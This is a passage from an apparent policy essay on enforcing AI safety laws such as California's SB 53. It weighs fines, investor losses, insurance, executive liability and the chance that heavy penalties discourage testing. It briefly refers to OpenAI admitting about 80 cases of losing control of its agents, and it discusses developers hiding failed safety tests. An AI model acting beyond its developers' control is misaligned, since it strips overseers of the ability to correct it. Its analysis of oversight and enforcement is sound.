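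The penalty in the case against OpenAI could be trivial or enormous, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only the 80 or so times that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents, and charged the $2,500 per defendant that the state wants, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it counted 100,000 customers who had received misleading assurances about safety, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. A judge could choose a lower rate, as the trial judge did with Johnson & Johnson.

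Businesses dislike this uncertainty. In a brief in the Johnson & Johnson case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that when advertising is a process, courts should count violations by the number of consumers a company advertised to, not the number of communications it sent. That rule would have helped a company that sent many messages to the same doctors, but it could hurt an AI developer, which might publish 30 safety statements and have millions of customers.

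The mesh case also shows what evidence the state needs. A published framework or blog post records exactly what the developer claimed. If a salesperson told a bank in conversation that the company tested its models thoroughly, the state would probably need a recording or a witness to prove what was said.

### Losses beyond the fine

An order that restricts a model can cost more than the largest fine. If OpenAI earned 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU, a figure chosen only for illustration, losing access to the EU market for about 55 days would cost it 3 per cent of its annual revenue, as much as the maximum fine. An order to build better test environments would cost less but could still delay research.

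Investors can impose a much larger loss than a fine would. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that companies lose about 25 per cent of their equity value when someone exposes a fraud. Press reports have put Anthropic's possible valuation at $1.5 trillion or more, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A 1 per cent fall from $1.5 trillion would erase $15 billion, about 15 times a fine of 3 per cent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

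A false safety report would probably hurt a developer's share price much less than accounting fraud would. Investors who learn that a company invented its profits have to revalue the whole business, but a false result on a biology safety test leaves the company's sales intact. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied a closer parallel, companies that broke American environmental laws. The companies' market values fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Pollution mostly harms people who don't do business with the company, so its customers have little reason to leave, and the same may be true of catastrophic AI risk.

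Unhappy shareholders may also have little power to replace the management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share with no economic rights that gives the company's founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust with no financial stake will elect most of the directors. This could make the company more willing to put safety ahead of profit, but it also means investors could do little except sell their shares or sue.

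Private lawsuits become easier once a developer's shares are publicly listed. Shareholders can sue a company that misled them, although they cannot sue under SB 53. In 35 per cent of the securities fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues collected, the company had failed to disclose some other legal violation. Shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's, for example, sued because it had not told them that much of its revenue depended on illegal price-fixing. A developer that hid a broken testing commitment could face a similar claim if the violation mattered enough to investors. A judgment against the developer would help those shareholders more than a settlement in which it admitted nothing.

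Insurers may have less influence. They could demand good testing before covering a developer, as fire insurers demand sprinklers. But Anthropic has warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by International Business Times. If nobody will sell insurance against such an incident, no insurer has a reason to check the tests. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer owns, and damages beyond that amount would add no deterrent.

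### Whether fines change conduct

The best evidence that modest enforcement can work comes from a study of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills (Shimshack and Ward, 2005). In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds, mostly because other mills learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

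The mills had numerical limits and reported their discharges regularly, so regulators could easily see who had broken the rules. AI developers have no common limits and do not have to file raw test results. A first fine for a missing transparency report might have a similar effect on other developers, because anyone can see whether a report exists. They would learn less from a fine for weak elicitation, especially if they could not tell which test would have been good enough.

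Very small fines can backfire. In an experiment at day-care centres in Israel, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. Companies may not respond as parents did, but an executive could similarly regard a $1 million fine as a fee for releasing a model a week early.

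### Small fines or stronger sanctions

There is a reasonable case that SB 53's small fines are enough. Anthropic, which endorsed the act, argued that it would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If that is true, most of them would gain little from non-compliance, and the law mainly has to stop them from letting those practices lapse. A developer that broke the law would also face bad publicity, and a lawsuit would let the state demand its internal messages. Anthropic had earlier proposed a law that would set flexible, lightweight standards and make it explicitly illegal for a developer to lie about compliance with its own framework.

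This argument works as long as developers want to run the tests anyway. It is much weaker for a company that has fallen behind its rivals and learns two weeks before a release that its model has crossed a threshold. Hiding the result could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company, and it might reasonably hope that nobody would find out.

Fines based on revenue would help with that case, but like any fine on a company, they may not deter its managers. Dyck and colleagues note that managers who own only a small part of a company may break the law even when the company loses more than it gains. The shareholders pay the fine, and the manager may already have collected a bonus for the release.

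Holding executives personally liable could also deter violations. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and made it a crime, punishable by prison, to knowingly certify a false one. A state could similarly require the executive who approves a model's release to sign its safety assessment. The cost might be worthwhile. Dyck and colleagues calculate that all of Sarbanes-Oxley's rules together would pay for themselves if they reduced the share of large companies starting a fraud by one percentage point. But executives might make sure that nobody told them about problems, so the law would also have to punish wilful ignorance.

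The power to halt a model, which California's expert panel proposed in November, works even when deterrence has failed. An official can order a halt without proving what anyone intended, and the order protects the public immediately. But a mistaken order could cost a developer more than any fine, so the developer would need a quick way to challenge it in court.

### Penalties that discourage testing

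Heavy penalties can also make developers test less. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that a company liable for its employees' crimes may avoid monitoring them, because the monitoring could produce evidence against the company. A developer may avoid optional tests for the same reason. If a test has a one in ten chance of producing a result that costs the developer $100 million in delays and lawsuits, its expected cost is $10 million on top of the price of running it.

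Larger fines would also give developers more reason to write vague frameworks that promise little, since each broken promise would cost them more, say $100 million instead of $1 million. Raising the penalty without setting a minimum standard could therefore lead to worse testing. The danger is smaller in the EU, where the law requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them whatever their own frameworks say.

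Legislators could reduce both problems by penalizing concealment much more heavily than an honest failure. A developer that found a fault in its own test and reported it promptly would pay little or nothing, while one that hid the fault would pay more than it could expect to gain. If a false report saved a company $100 million and the chance of a penalty was one in six, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million to deter it. That is more than the maximum EU fine for OpenAI, based on its 2025 revenue, so a regulator would also need the power to restrict the model or make the company give up its profits from it.
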